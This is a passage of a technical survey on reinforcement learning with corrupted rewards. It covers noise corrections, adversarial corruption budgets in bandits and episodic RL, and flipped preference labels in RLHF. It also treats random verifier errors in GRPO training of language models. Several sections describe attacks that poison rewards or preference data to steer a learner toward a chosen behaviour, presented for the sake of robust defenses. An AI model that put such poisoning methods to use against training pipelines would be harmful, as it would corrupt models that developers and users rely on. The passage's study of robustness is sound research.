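The surrogate reward beat no correction only at 30% flips, and many of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. This is unsurprising, because a longer episode still earns more when fewer than half the rewards are flipped. Both corrections made learning faster, however. At 40% flips, the agent went through 163 episodes in 10,000 steps without correction, 126 with the surrogate reward and 107 with the peer reward. Fewer episodes mean longer ones, so the agent learned to balance the pole sooner. At 10% flips, the peer reward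 was even faster than the true reward (86 episodes against 101), so removing noise can't be its only benefit. Wang and colleagues suggest that it may also encourage exploration or put the rewards on a more convenient scale.

### The distributional reward critic

Counting observed rewards separately for each state doesn't work when the agent rarely returns to the same state. *The Distributional Reward Critic Architecture for Perturbed-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Zhu and Perrault, 2024) replaces the counts with a neural network, the critic, so that what is learned in one state carries over to similar states. The method divides the range of rewards into equal intervals, and the critic learns to predict from the state and action how likely the observed reward is to fall in each one. The agent then takes the most likely interval as the true one and shifts the observed reward into it.

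In the delivery example, the critic would learn that the right door gives a reading of 0 with probability 45% and 1 with probability 55%, so it would assign a reward of 1 to every delivery there. The surrogate reward for each delivery is either 0 or 1.82, which is correct only on average. A network trained to predict the average reading would assign 0.55, and the agent would go to the neighbour.

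Chen and colleagues proved that a sufficiently flexible critic recovers the true rewards exactly, given the correct intervals and unlimited samples of every state and action. The proof assumes, as the majority vote does, that the true reward is deterministic and falls in the interval that the agent observes most often. It also assumes that the errors depend only on the true reward, but it does not require knowing or estimating the confusion matrix.

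A more general version doesn't require known intervals either. It sets the range from the 5th and 95th percentiles of the observed rewards and trains several critics with different numbers of intervals. In theory, the critics' prediction loss rises with the number of intervals up to the true number, then levels off. The method uses a vote among the critics to estimate where this happens.

The main experiments used four simulated robots, with the kind of noise the critic was designed for. A method counted as tied for best if it came within 5% of the top score. The critic with known intervals was best or tied in 35 of 48 settings, compared with methods that included surrogate rewards computed from the true confusion matrix. Among methods without prior information, the general version was best or tied in 33 of 48 settings, and the next-best method in 12. Its lead nearly disappeared under continuous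 noise, such as a normally distributed error added to every reward, where it was best or tied in 27 of 48 settings, compared with 24 for a network that predicts the average reading.

The critic can also fail when one reward dominates the data. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, nearly all the true rewards fell in the same interval. Chen and colleagues suspect that better rewards were too rare to change the predictions of the critic with known intervals, so it began to predict the common interval for everything, which left the agent with nothing to learn from.

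## Adversarial corruption within a budget

The corrections above work because random flips follow fixed odds. Against an adversary, any guarantee depends on the corruption budget.

Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, defined such a budget for bandits, with click fraud and fake reviews in mind. Each round goes as follows:

1. The learner sets a probability for each arm.
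2. The environment draws a true reward between 0 and 1 for every arm.
3. The adversary sees these rewards, the probabilities and the history, and may change any of the rewards.
4. The learner draws an arm and sees only that arm's reward, which may be false.

The corruption in a round is the largest change to any arm's reward, even if the learner doesn't draw that arm. The budget C caps the total corruption over all rounds. Every false reading uses up some of this budget, whereas in a CRMDP with a limited number of corrupt states, one corrupt state can give false readings forever without counting further against the limit.

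### Why standard methods are fragile

Active arm elimination, a standard method for bandits, tries the arms in turn and keeps a confidence interval around each arm's average reward. Once an arm's interval lies entirely below another's, the learner drops that arm for good. The learner bases these decisions on a number of early readings that grows only with the logarithm of T, the number of rounds. A few false readings at the start can therefore make it drop the best arm, much as they made the robot settle in the hall.

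Learners that never drop an arm can be just as vulnerable. Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, attacked an ε-greedy learner that explores less over time, and UCB, which picks the arm with the highest average plus a bonus for arms it has rarely tried. The attacker wants the learner to choose a worse arm, the target. Whenever the learner tries a different arm, the attacker lowers the reward just enough to keep that arm's average below the target's. It never changes the target's own rewards. The learner soon tries the other arms only rarely, so the attacker seldom has to act, and the total amount by which it changes the rewards grows in proportion to log T.

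In one simulation, the better arm's average reward was 0.1 higher. Over 10,000 rounds, the ε-greedy learner chose the worse arm 9,994 times under attack and 6 times without it. UCB, also under attack, chose the worse arm in all but two of 10 million rounds. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (Zuo, 2020) showed that an attacker can steer UCB over T rounds with total corruption on the order of √(log T), less than earlier attacks needed.

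Unlike the adversary in the budget model, Jun and colleagues' attacker sees which arm the learner chose before changing the reward, and it can change the reward by any amount. If it also knows the average rewards, it can steer any learner whose regret grows more slowly than T toward a target arm. By always subtracting the same amount from the better arms' rewards, it creates a consistent bandit problem in which the target is best. A good learner solves that problem quickly, which keeps the total corruption small. To resist, a learner has to try apparently worse arms more often, which reduces its reward even when nobody attacks.

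The same attack needs a large budget if the adversary must commit to its changes before the learner draws an arm, because it then has to lower the better arm's reward in every round in which the learner might choose that arm. In the simulation, this means a change of at least 0.1 in each of 10,000 rounds, for a total budget of at least 1,000. Making the adversary commit first protects only learners that choose at random, because an adversary can predict the next choice of a learner that follows a fixed rule, such as UCB.

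### An algorithm that gives bad arms another chance

Lykouris and colleagues made arm elimination robust by running many copies of it. The slower copies run in fewer rounds, so they encounter less of the corruption, and they can overrule the faster ones. The resulting bound on regret multiplies C by the usual regret of a bandit algorithm. Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, found a simpler algorithm, BARBAR, in which C is only an added term. It works in epochs:

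1. Start with an estimated gap of 1 for every arm. An arm's gap is the amount by which its average reward falls short of the best arm's.
2. Give each arm a quota of λ / (estimated gap)² pulls for the epoch, where λ is a constant. The length of the epoch is the sum of the quotas.
3. In each round, draw an arm at random with probability proportional to its quota.
4. At the end of the epoch, compute each arm's average reward from that epoch alone.
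5. Estimate the best arm's reward by subtracting 1/16 of each arm's old gap from its average and taking the highest result.
6. Set each arm's new gap to this estimate minus the arm's average, but no lower than 2⁻ᵐ after epoch m. Then begin the next epoch.

Suppose the arms are the kitchen, worth 0.8, and the hall, worth 0.3. After three epochs without corruption, the kitchen's gap is at the minimum of 0.125 and the hall's is about 0.5. Their quotas are 64λ and about 4λ, so the robot still spends about 6% of the next epoch in the hall. If false readings had made the hall look better, the robot would still spend a similar share of the epoch in the kitchen and could correct its estimates.

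Random drawing also means that a rarely used arm is no easier to falsify. In each round of an N-round epoch, the learner draws an arm whose quota is n pulls with probability n/N. If the adversary changes that arm's reward by a total of Cₘ over the epoch, the learner observes about Cₘ × n/N of that change. Averaged over n pulls, this shifts the arm's average reward by about Cₘ/N, whatever n is. For example, suppose the robot visits the kitchen in 600 of 10,000 rounds, and the adversary lowers the kitchen's reward by 1 in each of 500 rounds. About 30 of the visits then give false readings, so the average falls by about 30/600 = 0.05, which equals Cₘ/N = 500/10,000.

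As epochs get longer, the same amount of corruption does less damage, and BARBAR discards the readings from earlier epochs. With K arms, its regret is with high probability at most of the order of

K × C + the sum of 1/gap over the worse arms

where "of the order of" leaves out constants and logarithms, here and below. The learner doesn't need to know C. The constants are large, however. With the value of λ in the proof, two arms, 10,000 rounds and 95% confidence, the opening epoch alone would last about 17,000 rounds. The theorem therefore describes how regret grows and gives no useful guarantee for a run that short.

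### Losses that no learner can avoid

Some dependence on C is unavoidable. Gupta and colleagues consider two arms, one that always gives a reward of 0 and one that always gives 1. In each of the first 2C rounds, the adversary swaps the two rewards with probability one half. This uses an average of C of its budget and makes the arms look identical. Whatever the learner does, it loses an average of C in those rounds, even if it knows C.

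Gupta and colleagues left open whether any algorithm can remove the factor K from their upper bound. BARBAR can't avoid it. If the adversary sets the best arm's reward to 0 throughout a long epoch, all arms look equally good, and the next epoch divides its rounds evenly among them.

An adversary who sees the learner's choice can force a loss of order K × C on any learner. Suppose one of ten rooms is worth 1 and the others nothing, and the adversary can falsify 100 readings. If it sees where the robot goes, it can make the good room read 0 on the robot's first 100 visits there. The robot then has to visit every room about 100 times to be sure of finding the good one, which takes about 1,000 rounds. If the adversary must commit before the robot chooses, it has to falsify the good room's reading in every round, and its budget runs out after 100 rounds.

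With very many actions, learners need some structure that lets them generalise. In a linear bandit, an action's average reward is a weighted sum of d known features. If the adversary sees the action, the unavoidable loss is of order d × C. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) gives an algorithm that matches this up to logarithmic factors, even when the uncorrupted rewards change adversarially. *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (2026) studies contexts that follow a Markov chain and an adversary who doesn't see the current action. It proves a bound of order d√T + d^(3/2) × C for an algorithm that does not require C as an input.

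### A fixed budget and a constant fraction

Suppose the hall gives a reward of 1 in 50% of rounds and the kitchen in 50.5%, and both give 0 otherwise. The robot reads both sensors in every round and goes to whichever room has the higher average reading so far. An adversary falsifies both readings in one round out of every 100, making the hall read 1 and the kitchen 0. After 10,000 rounds, it has falsified 100 rounds and either stops or continues at the same rate forever.

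The table gives expected values, leaving out chance variation. The kitchen's lead is its average reading minus the hall's.

| Rounds | Kitchen's lead, 100 false rounds in all | Total loss | Kitchen's lead, 1% false forever | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | −0.005 | 50 | −0.005 | 50 |
| 20,100 | 0 | 100 | −0.005 | 100 |
| 100,000 | +0.004 | 100 | −0.005 | 500 |
| 1,000,000 | +0.005 | 100 | −0.005 | 5,000 |

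If the adversary stops, correct readings gradually outweigh the 100 false ones. The robot switches to the kitchen after about 20,000 rounds, and its total loss stays at about 100, the size of the budget. If the adversary continues, the robot keeps losing 0.005 every round. A better learning algorithm couldn't reliably avoid this, because an apartment with no corruption, where the hall yields a reward 50.5% of the time and the kitchen 50%, would produce nearly the same readings.

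Chance alone can produce a lead of 0.005 after 10,000 rounds, though rarely after a million.

When the robot reads both sensors every round, an adversary who falsifies a constant fraction of rounds can change the averages only by a limited amount. Falsifying 1% of rounds can reverse the order of two rooms only if their true averages differ by less than about 0.01, so it couldn't make a hall worth 0.3 look better than a kitchen worth 0.8. But if the robot reads only the room it visits, goes to the kitchen in just 1% of rounds, and the adversary sees where it goes, the adversary can falsify every kitchen reading by corrupting only 1% of rounds.

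When a developer keeps reusing a flawed training task, the total corruption grows throughout training, as it does with an adversary who never stops. If 100 of 10,000 tasks have wrong answer keys, the model trains on flawed tasks 100 times in one pass through the data and 1,000 times in ten passes. The fraction stays at 1%, so longer training doesn't dilute the errors. If the developer corrected the keys after the first pass, the total would stay at 100, which is a fixed budget. What the model learns from a flawed task may also affect other tasks, because it uses the same parameters for all of them.

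### Episodes with many steps

In episodic reinforcement learning, the agent acts for a fixed number of steps and then starts again. An adversary can corrupt where actions lead as well as what they earn. For example, the door to the kitchen might open into the shower room in a corrupted episode. *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2019) gave the first guarantees for this setting. The adversary in that paper may replace all rewards and transitions in up to C episodes. It sees the agent's policy before each episode, but not the random choices the agent will make.

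Arm elimination doesn't carry over directly, because trying all the remaining actions evenly can cause a loss that grows exponentially with episode length. Lykouris and colleagues therefore combine elimination with optimistic estimates of each action's value. In the tabular case, where the agent keeps separate estimates for finitely many states and actions, their regret bound is of order C√T + C², where T is now the number of episodes. They prove a similar bound for linear MDPs, in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear in known features. *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reduced the tabular bound to order √T + C², but its algorithm needs too much computation to be practical.

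*A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Dann and Zimmert, 2021) proves a regret bound that grows as √T + C for tabular problems, again with corruption of both rewards and transitions. This is the best possible growth in the worst case. The method doesn't require C as an input. Instead, it runs several learners side by side, each designed for a different amount of corruption, and compares their results to find which assumed amount is adequate.

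The regret bound depends on the function class, the set of functions the agent can use to estimate values. For linear MDPs, Wei and colleagues give a practical algorithm with regret of order √(CT) and an impractical one with regret of order √T + C. For a broader class of function approximators, they prove only the √(CT) bound, and the algorithm is again impractical.

The next table compares these expressions, leaving out constants, logarithms and problem size. If the total reward in an episode is at most 1, a bound larger than T guarantees nothing.

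| Regret bound | 100 corrupted in 10,000 | 100 corrupted in 1,000,000 | 10,000 corrupted in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C√T + C² | No guarantee | 110,000 | No guarantee |
| √T + C² | No guarantee | 11,000 | No guarantee |
| √(CT) | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| √T + C | 200 | 1,100 | 11,000 |

With 1% of episodes corrupted forever, the last bound approaches a loss of 0.01 per episode, while √(CT) stays at 0.1.

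Some published bounds grow more slowly than C. For example, *Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (2026) proves one of order U + √(UC), where U depends on the size of the problem and the gap between actions. Wei and colleagues point out that an earlier bound of this form uses a different definition of regret. Regret can be calculated from the true rewards or from the corrupted rewards that the agent received. If it is calculated from the corrupted rewards, a false reward for a worthless action counts as a gain and can cancel a real loss elsewhere. Gupta and colleagues argue that regret based on corrupted rewards is the wrong measure when the corruption comes from fake clicks or reviews.

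### Policy gradients with a corrupted fraction

The adversary in Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption*, may corrupt a fraction ε of all episodes. It sees each action and its result, then replaces the reward and the next state with anything it likes. Zhang and colleagues proved that for every algorithm there is an MDP in which, with probability at least one quarter, the final policy falls short of the best by at least

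ε / (2(1 − γ))

even with unlimited data. Here γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the shortfall is 0.5, where the largest possible return is 100. The proof uses two MDPs with different best policies, and the adversary makes one look like the other.

They also showed that the natural policy gradient, which accounts for how each step changes the policy's probabilities, is already somewhat robust. If false rewards stay between 0 and 1, it finds a policy whose shortfall is of order √ε. Each update estimates the value of actions by linear regression. Bounded errors in a fraction ε of the data can add an amount of order ε to the squared error of these estimates, and so an amount of order √ε to the error itself.

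If false rewards can be arbitrarily large, a few of them can dominate the regression. Zhang and colleagues' filtered policy gradient repeatedly fits the regression, looks for data points that pull it unusually hard in one direction, and removes some of them. Its shortfall is of order ε^(1/4). For ε = 0.01, the rates for bounded and unbounded false rewards are 0.1 and 0.32 before constants, both well above the lower bound's 0.01. Zhang and colleagues left open how much of this gap is unavoidable.

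Both guarantees require that action values are linear in known features and that training episodes start from a distribution that covers the states a good policy would visit. The second condition keeps the adversary from concentrating corruption on states the agent rarely sees. When the agent must explore for itself, the bound weakens to d² × ε^(1/7) for d features.

Zhang and colleagues tested a neural-network version on six simulated robot tasks with 1% of episodes corrupted. The attack reversed the sign of the rewards and multiplied them by up to 64. TRPO, an ordinary policy-gradient method, failed completely on all six tasks, while the filtered version did about as well as TRPO does without an attack. In a separate demonstration with a factor of 100, a simulated runner trained with TRPO learned to run backwards. On the hardest task, though, TRPO tolerated factors of up to 4, as the theorem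 about bounded rewards would suggest. Filtering worked better against larger false rewards because they were easier to detect. The results come from three runs per setting and one type of attack.

### Flipped preference labels

People who rate language models often compare two responses instead of giving a score. In a dueling bandit, which models this, the learner picks two actions and finds out which one the rater prefers. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (Di, He and Gu, 2024) adds an adversary who sees both actions and the true preference label and can flip the label up to C times. The model already accounts for ordinary disagreement between raters, since the better action wins only with a probability that depends on the difference in reward.

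Their algorithm fits a reward function to the labels but gives less weight to comparisons about which it is very uncertain. A false label in such a comparison could otherwise shift the estimate a lot. If rewards are linear in d known features, regret is of order

(d√T + d × C) / κ

and a lower bound nearly matches it. The constant κ is the smallest rate at which the probability of winning changes with the difference in reward. In the usual logistic model, this rate is 0.25 for two equally good actions but only about 0.007 when their rewards differ by 5. The bound can therefore be very large when some responses are far better than others. For the logistic model, Di and colleagues developed a second algorithm that removes κ from the √T term, but the term for corruption still contains it. When C is unknown, they have the learner assume a value for it.

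A learner can't always correct a flipped label by requesting more labels for the same episode and taking the majority. In *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026), each episode gets only one label.

Developers often train on a fixed set of comparisons collected in advance. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) assumes that an attacker inspects such a data set and alters a fraction ε of it, changing either the labels or the recorded behaviour. In the simplest version of the method, the learner looks for the reward function that best explains a fraction 1 − ε of the comparisons, ignoring those that fit worst. It then trains a policy on that reward with a method that tolerates corrupted data.

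The guarantee depends on how well the data cover the relevant behaviour. In linear MDPs, the bound on the loss is nearly proportional to ε, the corrupted fraction of the data, if the comparisons provide information about every feature. Under two weaker coverage conditions, the bounds are of order √ε and ε^(1/4). With 1% of the data corrupted, these rates are 0.01, 0.1 and 0.32, before factors for episode length and the number of features. More comparisons of the same kind don't lower these bounds, but comparisons that cover neglected behaviour might.

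## Random verifier errors in group-based training: the theory

GRPO standardises the verifier's verdicts within each group of responses, so a flipped verdict changes the advantage of every response in the group. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad and colleagues derived an equation for how a model's accuracy changes during training under uncorrected random flips. According to the equation, as long as J is positive, noise slows training but doesn't change the accuracy the model eventually reaches.

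### One prompt as a bandit

A model can word its answer to a prompt in many ways, but most answers follow one of a few recurring patterns, such as a standard solution method or a typical mistake. Rad and colleagues call these patterns reasoning modes and treat each as an arm of a bandit. Every mode is either correct or wrong, and p is the total probability of the wrong ones.

The simplest case has one correct and one wrong mode. The verifier accepts a response with probability

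q = 1 − false negative rate − J × p

and the standard deviation of the observed reward is σ = √(q(1 − q)). In a large group, an accepted response therefore has an advantage of (1 − q)/σ and a rejected one has −q/σ. Averaging over the flips gives

average advantage of a correct response = J × p / σ

average advantage of a wrong response = −J × (1 − p) / σ

The averages for correct and wrong responses differ by J/σ. For example, if the model is right half the time and both error rates are 25%, then q and σ are both 0.5. An accepted response gets +1 and a rejected one gets −1, so correct responses average 0.75 − 0.25 = +0.5 and wrong ones average −0.5. With a perfect verifier, the averages would be +1 and −1.

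The rest follows from the policy gradient:

1. Let a single parameter z control p through the logistic function, p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).
2. A wrong response changes z by α × its advantage × (1 − p), and a correct one changes z by α × its advantage × (−p), where α is the step size.
3. Weighting these changes by the probabilities p and 1 − p gives an average change in z of −α × p(1 − p) × J/σ.
4. A small change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much.

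Hence

rate of change of p = −α × (J/σ) × [p(1 − p)]²

This is a mean-field equation, so it follows the average update and ignores chance variation between groups. Rad and colleagues show that GRPO's clipping doesn't change the equation to first order when the steps are small.

If there are several modes on each side, the drift is multiplied by a further factor, which is the sum of the squared shares of the correct modes plus the same sum for the wrong modes. Ten equally common modes on each side give 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, compared with 2 for a single mode on each side, so learning starts ten times more slowly. (The equation above uses one parameter for both outcomes, which makes the factor 1.) When J is positive, the correct mode that was most common at the start eventually displaces the other correct ones, because the model samples and so reinforces it most often. This loss of variety happens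 even with a perfect verifier.

### Three regimes

Everything in the equation except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction of learning:

- If J is positive, p falls towards 0 and the model learns.
- If J is zero, the average update is zero and p only wanders by chance.
- If J is negative, p rises towards 1 and accuracy collapses.

The speed also depends on how hard the prompt is. With a perfect verifier, σ is √(p(1 − p)) and the speed is α × [p(1 − p)]^(3/2). It is highest when the model is right half the time and about 130 times lower when the model is right 1% or 99% of the time.

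### How much noise slows learning

Rad and colleagues write that the ratio of noisy to perfect learning speed is proportional to 1/J, which would mean that noise speeds up learning. Their example shows that they mean the ratio of learning times, since training with J = 0.5 takes about twice as many steps as training without noise.

That figure is exact for variants of GRPO that don't divide by the standard deviation. There, the speed is J times the noise-free speed at every p. A simplified equation on Rad and colleagues' project page also implies a slowdown of exactly 1/J, but it leaves out the effect of noise on σ. In standard GRPO this effect becomes large late in training. As wrong answers become rare, a perfect verifier gives nearly everyone the same reward, σ shrinks, and dividing by it magnifies the few differences that remain. A verifier with false negatives keeps rejecting some correct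 answers, so σ doesn't shrink to zero and the signal gets no such boost. After a long time t, the equation gives

p ≈ 4 / (α² × J × t²) if there are no false negatives

p ≈ σ₀ / (α × J × t) if there are some

where σ₀ = √(false negative rate × (1 − false negative rate)). With a step size of 1, these laws say that p reaches 0.01 after 20 time units with a perfect verifier, and after about 87 with 25% false positives and 25% false negatives. Solving the full equation from a starting point of p = 0.5 gives somewhat different times:

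| Verifier | Time to p = 0.1 | Time to p = 0.01 | Time to p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 5.3 | 20 | 63 |
| 50% false positives only (J = 0.5) | 8.2 | 29 | 90 |
| 25% of each (J = 0.5) | 12.7 | 96 | 880 |
| 50% false negatives only (J = 0.5) | 12.8 | 108 | 1,010 |

p eventually falls to 0 with all four verifiers, but the slowdown depends on the target. With 25% false positives and 25% false negatives, the slowdown factor grows from 2.4 to 4.9 to 14 as the target gets stricter. With false positives only, it is always below 2.

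Much of this widening comes from assuming very large groups. At p = 0.01, the equation has a perfect verifier separating correct from wrong responses by an average of 1/σ ≈ 10. In a group of eight, a single wrong response gets an advantage of −2.65 and the seven correct ones get +0.38, so the two can never be that far apart. Rad and colleagues treat small groups as a source of random fluctuation around the drift, but they change the drift too. For a finite group, J/σ in the equation becomes

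J × (average of S) / σ²

where S is the standard deviation of the rewards in the sampled group, which is zero when all of them are equal. For groups of eight and 25% of each error, learning is 2 times slower than with a perfect verifier at p = 0.5 and about 2.6 times slower as p approaches 0, where the ratio levels off. For groups of the size used in practice, the slogan therefore holds up better than the paper's own late-time laws suggest.

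### How a KL penalty changes the fate

The slogan fails if training includes a KL penalty. Let p_ref be the reference model's probability of a wrong answer and β the strength of the penalty. The equation becomes

rate of change of p = −α × (J/σ) × [p(1 − p)]² − β × p(1 − p) × [log(p / (1 − p)) − log(p_ref / (1 − p_ref))]

As p moves away from p_ref, the second term grows until it balances the first. Rad and colleagues proved that for any positive β there is exactly one such balance point and that p settles there from any start between 0 and 1. The table gives the final accuracy for a reference model that is right half the time and a step size of 1:

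| Verifier | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 93% | 99.7% |
| 25% of each error (J = 0.5) | 82% | 97% |
| 50% of each error (J = 0) | 50% | 50% |
| 75% of each error (J = −0.5) | 18% | 3% |

Weakening the penalty closes the gap between the first two rows, but training for longer doesn't. Noise lowers the limit whenever J is positive, because σ² equals J² × p(1 − p) plus the variance that the flips add. For every value of p, J/σ is therefore smaller than with a perfect verifier, so the reward has less influence relative to the same penalty.

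The exact percentages depend on a modelling choice. Rad and colleagues apply the reward through an ordinary gradient step but the penalty through a natural-gradient step, which makes the penalty relatively strong when p is near 0 or 1. If both used ordinary steps, the balance points would be closer to 0 or 1.

When J is negative, a KL penalty prevents total collapse, but the balance point is worse than the reference model, so a model that starts as a copy of the reference still loses accuracy. The project page says that the penalty can "rescue learning" in this case, but the paper more carefully says that it can't turn a misleading verifier into a useful one.

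Gupta and Joshi use the KL result to explain why some experiments find lasting losses from random noise. For instance, Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* that sampling more responses per prompt didn't close the accuracy gap. The theory predicts this gap because they trained with a KL penalty.

### The experiment

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to write Python programs. They ran unit tests on each program and then randomly flipped the verdicts at chosen error rates. Training ran for 1,410 steps, or two passes through 10,239 problems, with groups of eight responses and no KL penalty. They repeated each setting five times. The model solved 12.8% of 594 held-out problems before training.

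For comparison with these results, the last two columns of the table give the learning speed the equation predicts at the start of training, when the model is right 13% of the time, as a percentage of the speed with a perfect verifier.

| False positives | False negatives | J | Final accuracy | Gain, % of perfect verifier's | Predicted speed, large groups | Predicted speed, groups of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
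| 0% | 0% | 1 | 20.8% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% | 73 | 52 | 61 |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% | 40 | 52 | 33 |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% | 23 | 23 | 27 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.16% | −158 | −7 | −8 |

The comparison is rough because it treats all problems as equally hard and compares an initial speed with a total gain. Even so, the sign of J predicts the direction every time, and the version for groups of eight ranks the verifiers correctly. The large-group equation predicts the same speed for the second and third rows, although the verifier in the second row did clearly better.

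The experiment can't show whether noisy training would eventually catch up. Accuracy was still far from 100% even with a perfect verifier, and Rad and colleagues say that two passes leave the final outcome open.

### Which errors cost more

The two verifiers with J = 0.3 differ only in the kind of error they make, and the one with false negatives did better. The late-time laws of Rad and colleagues predict the opposite, since p falls as 1/t² without false negatives and only as 1/t with them. Rad and colleagues nevertheless take the result as support for these laws.

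The equation itself accounts for the result, because the late-time laws don't apply to a model that is wrong 87% of the time. At that error rate, the verifier with 70% false negatives accepts 3.9% of responses, so σ is 0.19 and J/σ is 1.55. The verifier with 70% false positives accepts 73.9%, so σ is 0.44 and J/σ is 0.68. Learning therefore starts 2.3 times as fast with false negatives as with false positives in the large-group equation, and about 1.25 times as fast with groups of eight. This is because the first verifier accepts only correct responses, while more than 80% of those accepted by the second are wrong.

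Swapping the two error rates has the same effect on σ as swapping p and 1 − p. False positives alone therefore slow training more than false negatives alone while the model is wrong more than half the time, and less after that. In the large-group equation with J = 0.5, going from 1% to 50% correct takes 29 time units with only false negatives and 108 with only false positives. From 50% to 99% correct, the two times are swapped. Rad and colleagues warn that false positives are especially dangerous. For random flips, this holds on hard problems but not on nearly solved ones.

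The theory's worst prediction is the size of the collapse. At J = −0.1, the predicted decline is so slow that accuracy should have fallen by less than one percentage point, but it fell nearly to zero. Rad and colleagues suggest, as a partial explanation, that a failing model may write longer responses. Any response over the 4,000-token limit gets a reward of 0, which adds false negatives and lowers J further. If they are right, the collapse was partly due to an error that depends on the response, which the theory leaves out.

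### What the model assumes

The predictions about where training ends assume fixed error rates. If the rates change, the equation still gives the direction of learning at each moment, but a J that starts positive may not stay positive. Egashira and colleagues also found that moderate random noise delays training without much effect on final performance, but systematic false positives, whose rate can rise as the model learns, can do lasting damage.

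The model must also produce some correct answers from the start. If p is exactly 1, it stays there, because the model produces no correct answers to reward. In a single group, a false positive can still strongly reinforce a wrong answer. Under random flips, every wrong answer is equally likely to benefit, so these effects cancel out on average.

The theory treats each prompt as a separate bandit, but in a real network all prompts share the same parameters. This sharing could help if correct verdicts on other prompts outweigh the false ones. Otherwise, it could spread the harm from false verdicts to other prompts.

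Finally, the flips must be independent of one another. Suppose the verifier reverses every verdict on a quarter of the prompts and makes no errors on the rest. This could happen if the answer key for those prompts is wrong and matches the model's usual mistake. Over all prompts, both error rates can be 25% and J can be 0.5, just as with independent flips. But J is −1 on the reversed prompts and 1 on the others. If each prompt is a separate bandit, the model would end up wrong on every reversed prompt and right on every other one, so its final accuracy would be 75% instead of 100%.

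Real verifier errors seem to cluster. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between checker failures on eight responses to the same prompt, where independent failures would give 0, although they note that the prompt's difficulty may explain part of it. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) examines clustering in 24,998 groups of eight responses sampled from Qwen2.5 models. Clustering matters because if the checker rejects all eight responses for the same reason, the model learns nothing from the correct ones.

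## Tests of noise tolerance and noise correction in language models

According to the equation from Rad and colleagues, randomly flipping verdicts slows learning without changing where it ends, as long as J is positive and there is no KL penalty. Some experiments on language models seem to confirm this and others to refute it. Much of the disagreement arises because researchers use "noise" to mean both verdicts that flip at random and answer keys that are wrong.

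### Flipping whole questions

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 math problems, using PPO with four responses per question and no KL penalty. For a random share of the questions, they reversed the verdict on every response. With no verdicts reversed, accuracy on the 500 MATH-500 problems rose from 5% to a peak of 75.85%. With verdicts reversed on 40% of the questions, it still reached 72.02%. At 50%, where J is zero, training failed.

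The smaller Qwen-2.5-3B also tolerated flips on 40% of questions, though it learned more slowly. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell to 0 with flips on 30%, although J was still 0.4. Lv and colleagues attribute this to Llama's weaker reasoning.

They also varied the accuracy of a learned reward model for open-ended conversation. With GPT-4o as the judge, the chat model trained with an 85%-accurate reward model beat the one trained with a 75%-accurate reward model by a net 4% of comparisons, and the one trained with a 65%-accurate reward model by a net 25%.

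Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for all of a question's responses together because they expected that flipping them for single responses would slow learning but barely affect the final result. A later experiment suggests otherwise.

### Flipping groups and single responses

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained models on 374 short Python problems, each with three unit tests. The reward was the share of tests a response passed. They used GRPO with 16 responses per problem, clipping and no KL penalty, and evaluated the models on 90 other problems using error-free verdicts.

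Reversing all verdicts for up to 20% of groups left Qwen3 8B's average score late in training within one percentage point of the noise-free 0.890. At 30%, the score was two points below the noise-free value. The uncertainty is larger than these differences, since at 20% the 95% interval runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better. The best score fell from 0.900 to 0.817 with 40% of groups reversed and to 0.599 with 50%, which is still above the untrained model's 0.487. Responses without a code block always received −0.25, so the model could still learn the format.

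The next table shows the best scores with 10% flips of different kinds.

| What flips together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| No flips | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| All verdicts in a group | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test's verdicts on all responses in a group | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| All verdicts on one response | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| Each verdict separately | 0.854 | 0.875 |

Flips on single responses lowered scores by three to five points, while flips across the group lowered them by at most 1.4 points. Many rows come from only one or two runs, but the pattern is the same for both models.

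All four kinds of flip have the same effect on a response's average reward. They differ once GRPO compares responses within a group. Reversing a whole group turns every reward r into 1 − r, which exactly reverses every advantage A. If this happens with probability f, then

average advantage = (1 − f) × A − f × A = (1 − 2f) × A

With 10% flips, the average advantage in every group is 80% of its noise-free value at any model accuracy. When each reward of 0 or 1 is flipped separately, the large-group formula from the previous section also gives 80% if the model is right half the time. At 99% accuracy it gives only 26%, because the flips keep the standard deviation of the rewards from shrinking as much as it would without noise.

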